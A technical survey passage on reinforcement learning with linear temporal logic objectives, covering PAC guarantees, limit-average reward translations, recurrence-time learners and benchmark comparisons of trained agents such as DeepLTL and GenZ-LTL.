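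An algorithm might also learn *in the limit*, meaning that the satisfaction probability of its policies converges with probability 1 to the best achievable one, with no bound known in advance on how long this takes. Neither pair of buildings prevents this. A learner that keeps pressing buttons will eventually see one work, and a learner that keeps sampling both rooms will eventually see a fall in the dangerous one. From then on it can choose correctly. Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether one algorithm could do this for all of LTL. Even with such an algorithm, a user who stopped it after a million steps without a fall could not be sure that its current policy was any good.

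The third option is to change the objective, either to a finitary formula or to something like LTL with weaker requirements. Yang and colleagues conjecture that schemes such as the lottery are PAC-learnable for any fixed parameters. The guarantee would then apply to the scheme's score, which may rank policies differently from the formula. At ζ = 0.99, for example, the lottery gave a slightly higher score to the building's old wing, where the patrolling robot was certain to fall eventually. With a small enough ε, a PAC learner for that score would very probably choose the old wing.

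## 2022 to 2026: guarantees regained under weaker demands or extra knowledge

In the impossibility proofs of 2021, the learner must maximise the exact probability of satisfying an unbounded formula, using a number of samples fixed in advance and with no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Dropping any one of these conditions makes a guarantee possible again, but the designer must then accept, respectively, a different objective, a learning time that nobody can state in advance, or an assumption about the environment that may be false.

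### Scores that late events barely change

A discounted total, a reward over a fixed number of steps and a geometric LTL formula all give little or no weight to events in the far future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* states this as a general condition. An objective that gives every run a score is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

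F *dock* does not meet this condition. For any H, a run that never reaches the dock and a run that first reaches it after step H can have the same first H steps, but the first run scores 0 and the second scores 1. Every LTL formula gives each run a score of 0 or 1, so to meet the condition for ε = 0.5, the first H steps must determine whether the formula is true. So only finitary LTL formulas meet the condition, which agrees with the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

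When runs are scored between 0 and 1, finitely many steps can be enough to estimate a run's score to within any ε > 0. Under F_c *dock*, two runs that agree for H steps can score differently only if the clock is still running after H steps. Their scores therefore differ by at most cᴴ, which is less than ε when H is large enough.

**Theorem.** Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee.

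The proof follows the same plan as the one for discounted LTL: cut each run off after H steps, store its history in the state, and pay its score at the end. To score a run that stops early, the learner continues it with endless repetitions of one fixed state and action. If H is the number that belongs to ε/3, this changes the score by at most ε/3. A PAC algorithm for total reward over H steps then finds a policy within ε/3 of the best for the truncated score. The truncation can cost another ε/3 for the policy itself and ε/3 for the best policy with which it is compared. (The paper works with halves and counts the truncation error only once, a slip that smaller fractions repair.)

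To run this algorithm, the learner has to find H. It can do so if the objective is *computable*, meaning that some program can compute a run's score to any desired accuracy after reading finitely many steps. The learner tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first H steps of every possible run are enough to compute its score to the accuracy required. The search always ends, by the same argument about infinite trees that showed Pnueli's eventualities have a hidden deadline.

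The guarantee is weaker in one respect than the one for finitary formulas, because it doesn't require the number of samples to grow at most polynomially. In a building with three places and two actions, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps, and H may be in the hundreds. The algorithm is therefore as impractical as the one for discounted LTL.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The paper's example is an objective that scores every run 1 except one, whose labels follow the pattern *abaabaaab*… with ever longer stretches of *a*. In a finite environment, a policy that looks only at the present state has zero probability of producing this run, so a learner can return any such policy without taking any samples. But the score is not continuous, since a run can follow the pattern for any number of steps, then leave it and still score 1.

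### Which substitutes for LTL qualify

A geometric LTL formula can have several clocks, so the proof for the whole logic first needs an exact definition of what such a formula means. *Computably Continuous* defines it by replacing each clock with an extra proposition e, which holds at each step with probability 1 − c. F_c p becomes ¬e U p, and G_c p becomes p U (p ∧ e). The score of a run is the probability that the resulting LTL formula is true.

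This definition removes the race between clocks that arose in the specification MDPs of Littman and colleagues. If p holds at every step, F_c G_c p now scores 1 instead of the 0.526 that the specification MDP gave at c = 0.9. A robot that never visits the landing now scores 0 under G_c F_c *landing* instead of 0.474. The two versions of geometric LTL are therefore different objectives, and a designer who writes a formula for one but translates it using the other may get an unexpected policy.

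If all the clocks expire at the same step, the truth of the formula depends only on the run up to that step. With n clocks this happens at each step with probability (1 − c)ⁿ, so two runs that agree for H steps have scores that differ by at most

(1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)ᴴ.

This bound goes to zero as H grows, so the objective is uniformly continuous. However, it greatly overestimates the H needed. For the grid-world formula about red, blue and green cells, with three clocks at c = 0.99, it gives 4.6 million steps for ε = 0.01 because it requires all three clocks to expire together. It is enough if the "until" clock expires, the outer "eventually" clock expires, and the inner one expires at that moment or later. This happens within 700 steps with a probability above 0.99.

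The theorem also covers discounted reward machines and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors, provided both factors are below 1. Their experiments use 0.99 and 0.99999, so everything after step H can add at most 0.99999ᴴ to the score. This bound falls to ε = 0.01 when H is about 460,000.

According to the paper, the same method works for the lottery of Hahn and colleagues, in which every accepting transition gives the agent a small chance of finishing, but this holds only if the designer also discounts the lottery's reward at every step. Without discounting, the hall with two buttons is a counterexample. A robot at the dock makes accepting transitions forever and so scores 1 for any ζ below 1, while a robot in the pit scores 0. The score is exactly the satisfaction probability of F *dock*, so the impossibility proof applies unchanged. Eventual discounting fails for the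 same reason, because it does not discount the time before the first accepting state. The 2021 conjecture that such substitutes are PAC-learnable at fixed parameters therefore holds for only some of them.

### Why an average reward needs memory

Other researchers kept the formula but dropped the requirement that an agent learn within a fixed number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) settled two of the questions that Alur and colleagues had left open: a translation into limit-average reward can preserve the best policies for every LTL formula without depending on the transition probabilities, and an agent can learn the best policies for any LTL formula in the limit.

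Their example of a car that should visit the petrol station exactly once also shows why the translation needs a reward machine. Suppose the reward depends only on the present move, and let r be the reward for staying at home for one step. A car that makes one trip and then stays at home has a limit-average reward of r, because a single trip does not affect an infinite average. A car that never leaves home also averages r, but it violates the formula. So if the first policy is optimal for the reward, the second is too, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

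A machine with three states can track whether a car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per step in the "one visit" state and 0 in the others, only a car that makes exactly one visit has an average reward of 1.

### Paying for one way of satisfying the formula

The general construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then compute the accepting end components of the product MDP, the regions where the agent can satisfy the formula. However, a reward of 1 for each step inside these regions does not ensure that the agent satisfies it. Suppose the goal is GF *landing* in a building with a hall and a landing. The two places form an accepting end component because the robot can go back and forth between them forever. But if the robot can also wait in the hall, it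 can receive 1 per step there without ever returning to the landing.

Le and colleagues therefore use *accepting simple end components*, which permit exactly one action in each state. In this building, the component's only actions are going from the hall to the landing and from the landing to the hall. An agent that follows these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, and so satisfies the formula. Every accepting end component contains a simple one.

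1. List enough simple components to cover every product state that belongs to one. If a state belongs to several on the list, use the first.
2. Keep track of the automaton's state.
3. Pay 1 for each step in a listed component while the agent takes the prescribed actions, and 0 for steps elsewhere.
4. If the agent takes any other action in a listed component, pay 0 from then on.

From any state in a listed component, the prescribed actions satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the agent loses nothing by following them. Earlier rewards for GF *landing* were given for each visit, which could lead the agent to risk failure in order to visit more often. Here every step of the round gives a reward of 1, so the average is 1 however long the robot takes to return to the landing.

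The correctness proof uses two inequalities. First, every policy's average reward is at most its satisfaction probability, since a run has an average of 1 only if it stays in a listed component and follows the prescribed actions. Second, for every policy π, some policy has an average reward at least as high as π's satisfaction probability. This policy copies π until it reaches a listed component, then follows the prescribed actions. The best average reward therefore equals the best satisfaction probability, and any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. Alur and colleagues had ruled out this kind of robustness for translations of safety goals into discounted reward.

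### When the possible transitions are unknown

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records each transition of the product that occurs as the agent acts, and searches for simple components using only the recorded transitions. A deviation from the prescribed action still stops the rewards, but a newly discovered transition restarts them, because it may change which components exist.

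There are finitely many transitions, so the record changes finitely often. After the last change, an agent that keeps earning rewards repeats the same few actions forever. With probability 1, it has by then seen every possible outcome of these actions, so the component in the record also exists in the real environment. The machine may reward the agent for a dangerous room until the first fall, but a finite number of undeserved rewards does not affect the long-run average.

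This can take an enormous amount of memory. With three places, three automaton states, two actions and three possible next places, there are 54 possible transitions and 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible records. A single run goes through at most 55 of them, but a learner that treats each record as a separate task state has to start learning again whenever the record changes. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

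The result is consistent with the earlier proof that no single machine works for GF *landing* in all environments, because that proof is about machines that read only labels. The machine in this result reads the environment's states and is built for a particular set of states and actions.

Milad Kazemi and colleagues had published a more limited translation into average reward in 2022. It covers *absolute liveness* formulas, which stay true of a run when any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. GF *landing* and FG *dock* have this property, but G *safe* and ¬*stairs* U *dock* do not. Kazemi and colleagues wanted agents to learn without returning to the start after each episode, so they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can therefore recover from any mistake. Le and colleagues need neither restriction, but their learner must be able to return to the start.

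### Learning the average reward in the limit

The translation produces an average-reward problem that the known algorithms for such problems did not cover. Their convergence proofs assume, for example, that the agent can always return to an earlier state, but a car that has visited the station twice can never return to the state "one visit".

Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the agent runs a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities sum to about 1.64 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. A policy whose average reward is g below the best loses roughly g × k in total discounted reward, and this loss exceeds the permitted error once k is large enough. From then on, every successful round returns a policy with the best average reward, and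 hence the best satisfaction probability.

This last step works for deterministic policies that depend only on the current product state, because there are finitely many of them and so g cannot be arbitrarily small. The lemma also covers randomised policies, but it is false for them. A policy that makes a mistake with probability 1/k² in round k could stay within the permitted error in every round and never be exactly optimal, although its value would still converge to the optimum.

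Nobody can say in advance when the good rounds begin. The robot that had to choose between a short, risky route to the dock and a long, certain one needs a discount factor above 0.993, which it has from round 143 on. If the short route saved 1,500 steps instead of 15, the robot would choose wrongly until about round 14,200. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) criticizes existing LTL algorithms with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters in practice and because they need too many samples. Raising the discount factor on a fixed schedule addresses the problem of choosing parameters but not the need for too many samples.

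### Knowing the smallest probability

A fixed number of samples is enough if the learner knows a suitable fact about the environment. The oldest such fact is the smallest positive transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, a risk is either zero or at least p, which rules out the troublesome small risks in between. If the learner tries an action n times, the probability that it never sees a given possible outcome is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, 6,905 tries bring this below 0.1 per cent.

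The learner can thus find out, with any desired confidence, which transitions are possible. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out that the possible transitions alone determine the states from which an agent can satisfy a formula with probability 1. The remaining problem is to maximize the probability of reaching those states.

Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues gave a PAC algorithm of this kind for "eventually" goals in 2014 and described how to extend it to LTL. An algorithm by Pranav Ashok and colleagues (2019) can be stopped at any time and reports an interval for the highest achievable probability of satisfying the goal. Yang and colleagues class this as a best-effort guarantee because in the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1.

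### Knowing how long a run takes to settle

The smallest transition probability can be a poor guide, because one rare transition in an unimportant part of the building lowers it for the whole task. Several papers use a length of time instead. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu's 2014 algorithm relies on a mixing time, the time a policy takes to come close to its long-run behaviour. The algorithm must also be given the set of possible transitions.

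The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) does not need that list of transitions. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set again and again. The *ε-recurrence time* T is the smallest number of steps such that a run has visited every state of such a set twice within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. What the agent has seen after T steps is probably representative of what it would see if the run continued forever.

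In the hall with two buttons that work once in a thousand presses, T is about 2,300 for ε = 0.1. If the learner knows only the smallest probability, a lemma in the paper gives an upper limit of

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p^|S|),

which is about 18 billion for the same hall. (The proof assumes that some path of |S| steps visits every state that matters, which is false for a hub with many spokes.) A direct estimate of T is therefore worth far more than p.

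Their algorithm explores by optimism.

1. Treat an action in a given state as known after k tries. Until then, assume that it leads to a place where the formula is certain to be satisfied.
2. Compute the best policy in this model.
3. Follow it for T steps from the start, and update the model.
4. Repeat until the agent knows every action in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

The agent treats an untried action as perfect, so it favours that action until it has enough data. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the agent follows policies more than 9ε below the best for at most about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. As the buttons become less reliable, T grows, which raises the permitted number of samples, so the result does not contradict the impossibility proof.

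Perez and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets k, the number of tries of each action in each state, at about 71 million to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it produce was optimal. On a chain of 8 states, much smaller values of k usually worked too. They conclude that the bounds could be tightened.

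For "eventually" goals, Jakub Svoboda, Suguman Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee (2024) use the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to the target on the runs that reach it. If this distance is D for a best policy, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than D/ε steps. A deadline of D/ε steps therefore lowers the policy's satisfaction probability by at most ε, and F *dock* with a deadline is finitary. If D is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the robot can learn to dock within 10,000 steps and will be nearly optimal for docking at any time. The designer no longer needs to treat the deadline as part of the task, but has to be right about D.

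### Guessing the missing number

Palasamudram and colleagues turn a PAC algorithm that requires knowing the smallest probability into an algorithm that does not. Stage k assumes that the smallest probability is 1/2ᵏ, and the permitted error and failure probability are each set to 1/2ᵏ. The PAC guarantee applies once the assumed value is low enough. When the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policies and the next best, any policy that meets it is exactly optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some stage.

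If the buttons in the hall work once in a thousand presses, the guess is low enough from stage 10 on, and the chance that any later stage fails is at most 0.2 per cent. If they work once in a million presses, the guarantee starts at stage 20, but a robot at stage 10 cannot tell which of these cases it is in.

Within each stage, the learner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability from every state. For the robot that can wait outside the dock or enter with a 0.8 chance of success, the upper bound again stays at 1. The algorithm therefore merges each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. This removes the option to wait, and both bounds converge to 0.8.

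For deterministic policies, the earlier method of Le and colleagues returns only optimal policies after some finite round, although Palasamudram and colleagues write that it guarantees only that the value of the policies converges. Their advance is to express when the guarantee begins in terms of properties of the environment rather than a discount factor. The new algorithm handles "eventually" goals directly, but other LTL goals first have to be reduced to reaching the right set of states.

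### Q-learning without a discount factor

Both methods can require the agent to store a model of its environment, with an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove convergence for a learner that stores only a value and a visit count for each state-action pair. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, it stores 8,000 numbers instead of 4 million. The algorithm, Quasar, is ordinary Q-learning without the discount factor. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other final states at 0, and starts all remaining estimates at 0.

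Its guarantee requires that no end component contains a non-final state, so that every policy eventually reaches a final state. The hall with two buttons meets this condition if the robot must keep pressing, since it finishes either at the dock or in the pit. The expected time to a final state then limits how slowly errors can shrink. Let w(s) be the longest average time to a final state from state s under any policy. Each step lowers w by at least 1 on average. Dividing the error in each state by w(s) gives a scaled error, and an exact update multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/w_max, where w_max is the largest value of w. For buttons that work once in a thousand presses, this factor is 0.999. Errors shrink as they would under a discount factor of 0.999, but the values remain true probabilities, and the learner does not have to know w.

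The robot that can wait outside the dock violates the condition, because waiting is an end component. In this case, a lucky streak could leave an undiscounted learner waiting forever. Chang and Bansal reply that merging end components reduces every environment to one that meets the condition. But merging them requires knowing which transitions are possible, and Quasar does not keep that information. For environments where the agent can idle, the proof therefore applies only after someone or something else has found the idle loops.

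### Guarantees by objective and assumption

All the learners in the table know the environment's states and actions. "Eventually optimal" means that, with probability 1, the learner produces only optimal policies after some finite time, but it cannot tell when that time has been reached.

| Objective | What else the learner must know | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary formulas | Nothing | PAC, with polynomially many samples | Yang and colleagues |
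| Computable scores, such as geometric LTL | Nothing | PAC for the score, with a possibly enormous number of samples | *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* |
| All of LTL | Smallest positive transition probability | PAC | Brázdil and colleagues |
| All of LTL | Possible transitions and mixing time | PAC | Fu and Topcu |
| All of LTL | Recurrence time | PAC, with samples polynomial in that time | Perez and colleagues |
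| "Eventually" goals | Average length of successful runs | PAC | Svoboda and colleagues |
| All of LTL | Nothing | Eventually optimal, for deterministic policies | Le and colleagues |
| "Eventually" goals | Nothing | Eventually optimal | Palasamudram and colleagues |
| "Eventually" goals | That every policy reaches a final state | Values converge with probability 1, without a model | Chang and Bansal |

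## 2021 to 2026: experiments with trained agents

Most of the theorems so far concern environments with finitely many states. A robot with joints and a camera does not have finitely many states, so researchers train neural networks to choose its actions and evaluate them by experiment. LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, trains one network for many formulas by giving it the current observation and the formula. As the agent completes parts of the task, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to describe only what remains. For example, F(*pickup* ∧ F *delivery*) becomes F *delivery* once the taxi has picked up its passenger. LTL2Action covers only tasks that a finite run can complete, but later studies still use its two test environments, a grid of letters and a floor with coloured zones.

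### A policy trained on random errands

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) extended the approach to goals without an end, such as GF *blue* ∧ GF *green*. In each training episode, the agent is given a random list of stages instead of a formula. Each stage has some labels to reach and some to avoid. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent finishes the list, or −1 if it reaches a label that the current stage forbids. All other steps give a reward of 0. The lists start with a single target and grow longer as the agent improves.

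The formula comes in only after training:

1. Translate it into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. List the paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path gives a list of stages.
3. Estimate the value of each list with a network that the agent learned during training, and choose the best.
4. Follow that list until the automaton changes state, then go back to step 2.

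The list is endless for GF *blue* ∧ GF *green*, so the program cuts it off after k visits to an accepting state. The agent therefore plans for a fixed number of rounds and maximises a lower bound on its discounted chance of completing them.

A training run earns 1 if it reaches the absorbing state for satisfying the formula, −1 if it reaches the one for violating it, and 0 if it reaches neither. If every run reached one of the two states and rewards were not discounted, the average reward would be 2p − 1, where p is the satisfaction probability, and would rank policies in the same order as p. The rankings can differ when some runs reach neither state. Suppose the robot can reach green only by crossing a narrow bridge, from which it slips into blue 60 per cent of the time. Crossing satisfies ¬*blue* U *green* with probability 0.4, while standing still never satisfies it. But crossing earns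 an average reward of −0.2 and standing still earns 0, so the agent learns to stand still.

Jackermeier and Abate also discount every step. They consider eventual discounting, which ties the reward more closely to the probability of satisfying the formula, but they prefer an agent that finishes quickly, even if it succeeds slightly less often.

They trained each method for 15 million steps in three simulated environments: a 7 × 7 grid of letters, the coloured zones, and a flat world where several labels can hold at once. They then tested the methods on 16 formulas that a finite run can satisfy, with five training runs per method and 500 episodes per run. GCRL-LTL, a method from 2023, learns a policy for each label and combines them by searching the automaton. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the formulas in each environment.

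| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.41–0.79 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Zones | 0.14–0.93 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Flat world | 0.07–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.86–1.00 |

DeepLTL was usually faster too. In the zones, it needed between 106 and 303 steps on average, depending on the formula, while GCRL-LTL needed between 137 and 452. GCRL-LTL completes one subtask at a time without regard to the next, so it may go to the nearest blue zone even if another is closer to the green zone it must reach next.

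### Counting rounds

The formula GF *blue* ∧ GF *green* requires an agent to visit blue and green infinitely often, which cannot be checked in a finite episode. Jackermeier and Abate therefore counted visits to accepting states, which correspond to completed rounds. On six tasks of this type, DeepLTL averaged between 1.7 and 17.8 rounds per episode, and GCRL-LTL averaged between 1.3 and 7.2. DeepLTL averaged more rounds than GCRL-LTL on every task.

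These counts show that the agent can finish a round and start another, a real achievement for a policy that never saw the formula in training. They do not estimate the probability of satisfying the formula, because an agent that crashes after 17 quick rounds fails it, while a slow agent that never crashes satisfies it. An average also hides the spread, since four rounds per episode could mean four every time, or eight in half the episodes and none in the rest. A bounded goal, such as "complete three rounds within the episode", would have given a success rate that readers could interpret.

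### Gradients through a simulator

DeepLTL gives a reward during training only when a list of stages ends. If the agent's body is harder to control, an agent that starts with random movements may never receive a reward. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses simulators that compute how a small change in each action would alter everything that follows.

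Their introductory example shows why an exact formula gives such a learner little useful feedback. A car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant rate a. It must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 metres ahead and never enter the grass just beyond. It stops after 50/a metres, so the satisfaction probability is 1 if a is between 2.5 and 5 m/s² and 0 otherwise. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², braking slightly harder leaves the probability at 0, so the learner cannot tell from it that braking harder would help.

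The method therefore assigns each label a probability instead of treating it as true or false. If a signal exceeds its limit by g, the label holds with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, one for each of its ordinary states. The reward and discount factor come from the 2019 scheme with two discount factors, averaged with these probabilities as weights. All these quantities change smoothly with the robot's actions.

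The tests used a cart with a pole and three simulated robots with one, two and four legs, in runs of 1,024 steps. The legged robots had to keep the torso above a critical height at every step, repeatedly raise it 5 cm above that height, and at some point exceed a set speed and later stop. The formula for stopping, F(*speed* < 0), strictly requires only that the robot move backwards for a moment, so it may then start running again. The tests compared two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two standard ones that do not, PPO and SAC.

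On the cart, the gradient methods, SHAC and AHAC, reached a return above 0.8 within 20 million steps, while every SAC run and one of the five PPO runs still had no meaningful return after 100 million. On the two-legged robot, the gradient methods passed 0.9, PPO settled on a worse policy and SAC failed. With exact labels instead of soft ones, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. All four algorithms learned the task when it was a single "eventually". So the advantage comes from combining gradients with soft labels, and it matters for complicated formulas.

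The paper uses the return, which lies between 0 and 1, as a proxy for the satisfaction probability, but its appendix describes how the two can differ. One robot visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and then never again, and another visits one every 1,000 steps forever. Only the second satisfies the formula. With the discount factors of the 2019 experiments, 0.99 and 0.99999, the first would have a return of over 0.9999 and the second 0.504. A return above 0.9 therefore shows only that the robot did well for a few hundred steps. The starting position was the only random element in these environments, so the tests did not include the small risk at every step that makes unbounded safety hard to achieve.

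Soft labels introduce such a risk into the calculation even when the robot runs none. Suppose the torso stays 5 cm above its limit, with lengths measured in centimetres. Each step then counts as safe with probability 0.9933, and after 1,024 steps the automaton assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the robot having kept the rule, although it never broke it. At 10 cm, that probability is 0.95. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that the label probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance from the limit, and rely on the computer's rounding to make them so.

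The paper also bounds the difference between the soft return and the exact one. With a single label that is wrong with probability e, the bound is 1/(1 + (1 − β)/e), where β is the discount factor in accepting states. β must approach 1 for the return to match the formula, but the bound then also approaches 1 and guarantees nothing, unless e shrinks faster than 1 − β. For n labels the paper replaces e with eⁿ, as though all of them had to be wrong together, but one wrong label is enough to break an "always". If two labels must both hold for ever, each by a margin of 5 cm, and β is 0.99, the paper's bound is 0.0045 but the true difference is about 0.47.

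### Rewriting the formula

Sometimes the formula is correct but too coarse to guide learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example with nine rooms, where the agent must pass through a middle region before reaching its goal. Part of that region is a trap. An agent that enters the trap completes the first stage of the task by reaching the region, but it can never get out to reach the goal.

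Their program, AutoSpec, works with a specification language called SpectRL, which has four constructions: achieve b, do φ while ensuring b, do φ and then ψ, and do φ or ψ. It turns the task into a graph whose edges are small reach-and-avoid tasks, each with its own learned policy. If a policy's success rate is below a threshold that the user sets, AutoSpec samples its runs and tries four repairs in order:

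1. Shrink the target to the part that the agent has managed to reach, and remove places where runs went wrong from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint.
3. Remove starting places from which the agent failed, such as the trap.
4. Add a different route through the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first repair that lifts the success rate above the threshold and retrains the policies. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, though the converse need not hold. The highest achievable satisfaction probability can therefore fall but never rise, so a repair helps only if the learner gets closer to the new maximum than it got to the old one. They combined AutoSpec with two existing learning algorithms and report that agents could then solve more complex control tasks.

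The paper calls SpectRL a "finitary" fragment of LTL, but in a looser sense than Yang and colleagues. "Achieve b" has no deadline, so no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent satisfies it. "Ensuring b" applies only until the agent completes the accompanying task, so SpectRL never requires an agent to stay safe forever. A finite run can therefore show that the agent has succeeded.

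### A common test

Each of these studies used its own formulas and settings. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on the same tasks in *SpecRLBench*: LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, RAD-embeddings and GenZ-LTL. RAD-embeddings gives the policy a compressed description of a finite automaton. GenZ-LTL, the benchmark team's own earlier method, shows the policy only its current subgoal. The benchmark has 19 variants of three basic environments. Episodes last at most 75 steps in the letter environment and at most 1,000 in the zone environment. In the third environment, a robot arm has to reach or avoid coloured regions in space.

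All methods trained for 15 million steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for touching something forbidden. The "familiar" formulas in the table come from the same distribution as the training tasks and have two or three subgoals, while the "new" ones have five. Each figure is the success rate over five training runs with 100 episodes each.

| Environment and formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
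|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, familiar | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Letters, new | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Zones, familiar | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Zones, new | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Arm, familiar | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Arm, new | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

DeepLTL's success rates on letters and zones are clearly lower in Guo and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper, where they never fell below 0.90. The two papers use different formulas, and Guo and colleagues also changed some settings to make the comparison fair. A success rate of 0.97 on one list of formulas is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on others.

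A run can fail by breaking a rule or by running out of time. On the new letter formulas, DeepLTL broke a rule in only 3 per cent of runs, and another 27 per cent reached the 75-step limit undecided. Without the limit, its satisfaction probability could be anything from about 0.70 to 0.97. For GenZ-LTL, the range is 0.94 to 1. If the limit is part of the formula, the success rate estimates the satisfaction probability directly.

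Training imposes a different deadline from the test. The discount factors are 0.94 for letters, 0.99 for the arm and 0.998 for zones, and discounting at these rates is equivalent to random deadlines averaging about 17, 100 and 500 steps. Finishing a letter task at step 75 counts as a full success in the test, but in training the reward for it, discounted to the start of the episode, is less than 0.01. An agent that learns to hurry may therefore take risks that lower its success rate in the test.

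Success rates were also lower with a four-legged robot than with a simple rolling one, with camera images than with distance readings, and with moving zones than with fixed ones. When two robots had to reach regions together using policies trained for a single robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69 per cent of the time and DeepLTL 51 per cent. Collisions did not count as failures.

### What a violation rate says about "always"

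The benchmark also includes goals such as GF *blue* ∧ GF *green* ∧ G ¬(*yellow* ∨ *magenta*). Guo and colleagues define the success rate of such goals as 0. They also report the share of runs that touch a forbidden region and the average number of visits to accepting states in the remaining runs.

| Recurrence goals | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: violations | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
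| Letters: visits | 2.2 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Zones: violations | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Zones: visits | 30.3 | 44.6 | 54.9 |

The visit counts exclude every run with a violation, so an agent that often commits violations can still have a high average. The counts also don't fit the stated run lengths. A letter goal requires five different letters per round, so 75 steps allow at most 15 rounds, far fewer than the reported 49.5. In the zone environment, where an episode is supposed to end after 1,000 steps, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 visits for "eventually stay in yellow for ever". Either the runs exceeded the stated limits or the counts measure something else, and the paper does not specify which. On the arm, the corresponding average was 1.00, although a gripper that stayed in the target region should have collected a visit at every step.

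The missing run length matters because, if the risk at each step is constant, longer runs are more likely to break the rule. If 4 per cent of runs break it within T steps, 34 per cent would break it within 10T and 98 per cent within 100T. DeepLTL's rate of 34 per cent would reach 98 per cent at 10T. But the risk may not be constant. The failures might all come early, from awkward starting positions, and the surviving agents might be safe for ever. A single rate cannot distinguish these cases, but a graph of when the violations happened could help.

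Even if no test run contains a violation, the agent may not satisfy the unbounded formula, because the true risk could be very small rather than zero. But 500 runs without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per run is below 0.6 per cent, which is strong evidence that the agent meets the goal "no violation within one run".

### Labels and physical robots

The success rates above all come from simulators, where the exact position of everything is known. In the benchmark's navigation tasks, the program compares the robot's true position with the true boundaries of each region and passes the resulting labels to the automaton, even when the policy receives only camera images. Bozkurt and colleagues likewise compute their labels from exact heights and speeds, and Jackermeier and Abate assume that the labelling function is given. AutoSpec can narrow the region that a label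 covers, but its proof assumes that the original labels are correct. The arm in the benchmark only reaches for places and doesn't grasp anything.

A physical robot infers its labels from sensors, which make mistakes, and formulas with no time limit are extremely sensitive to those mistakes. Suppose a detector wrongly reports *dock* once in a thousand steps on average, independently at each step. For a robot that never goes near the dock, the automaton for F *dock* records success with probability 0.095 within 100 steps, 0.63 within 1,000 steps, and 1 if there is no limit. Judged by the detector's labels, every policy then satisfies the unbounded formula with probability 1. If the detector instead wrongly reports falls at that rate, every policy satisfies G *safe* with probability 0. Even a rare error therefore gives all policies the same score when there is no time limit, while a deadline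 of 100 steps keeps its effect below 10 per cent.

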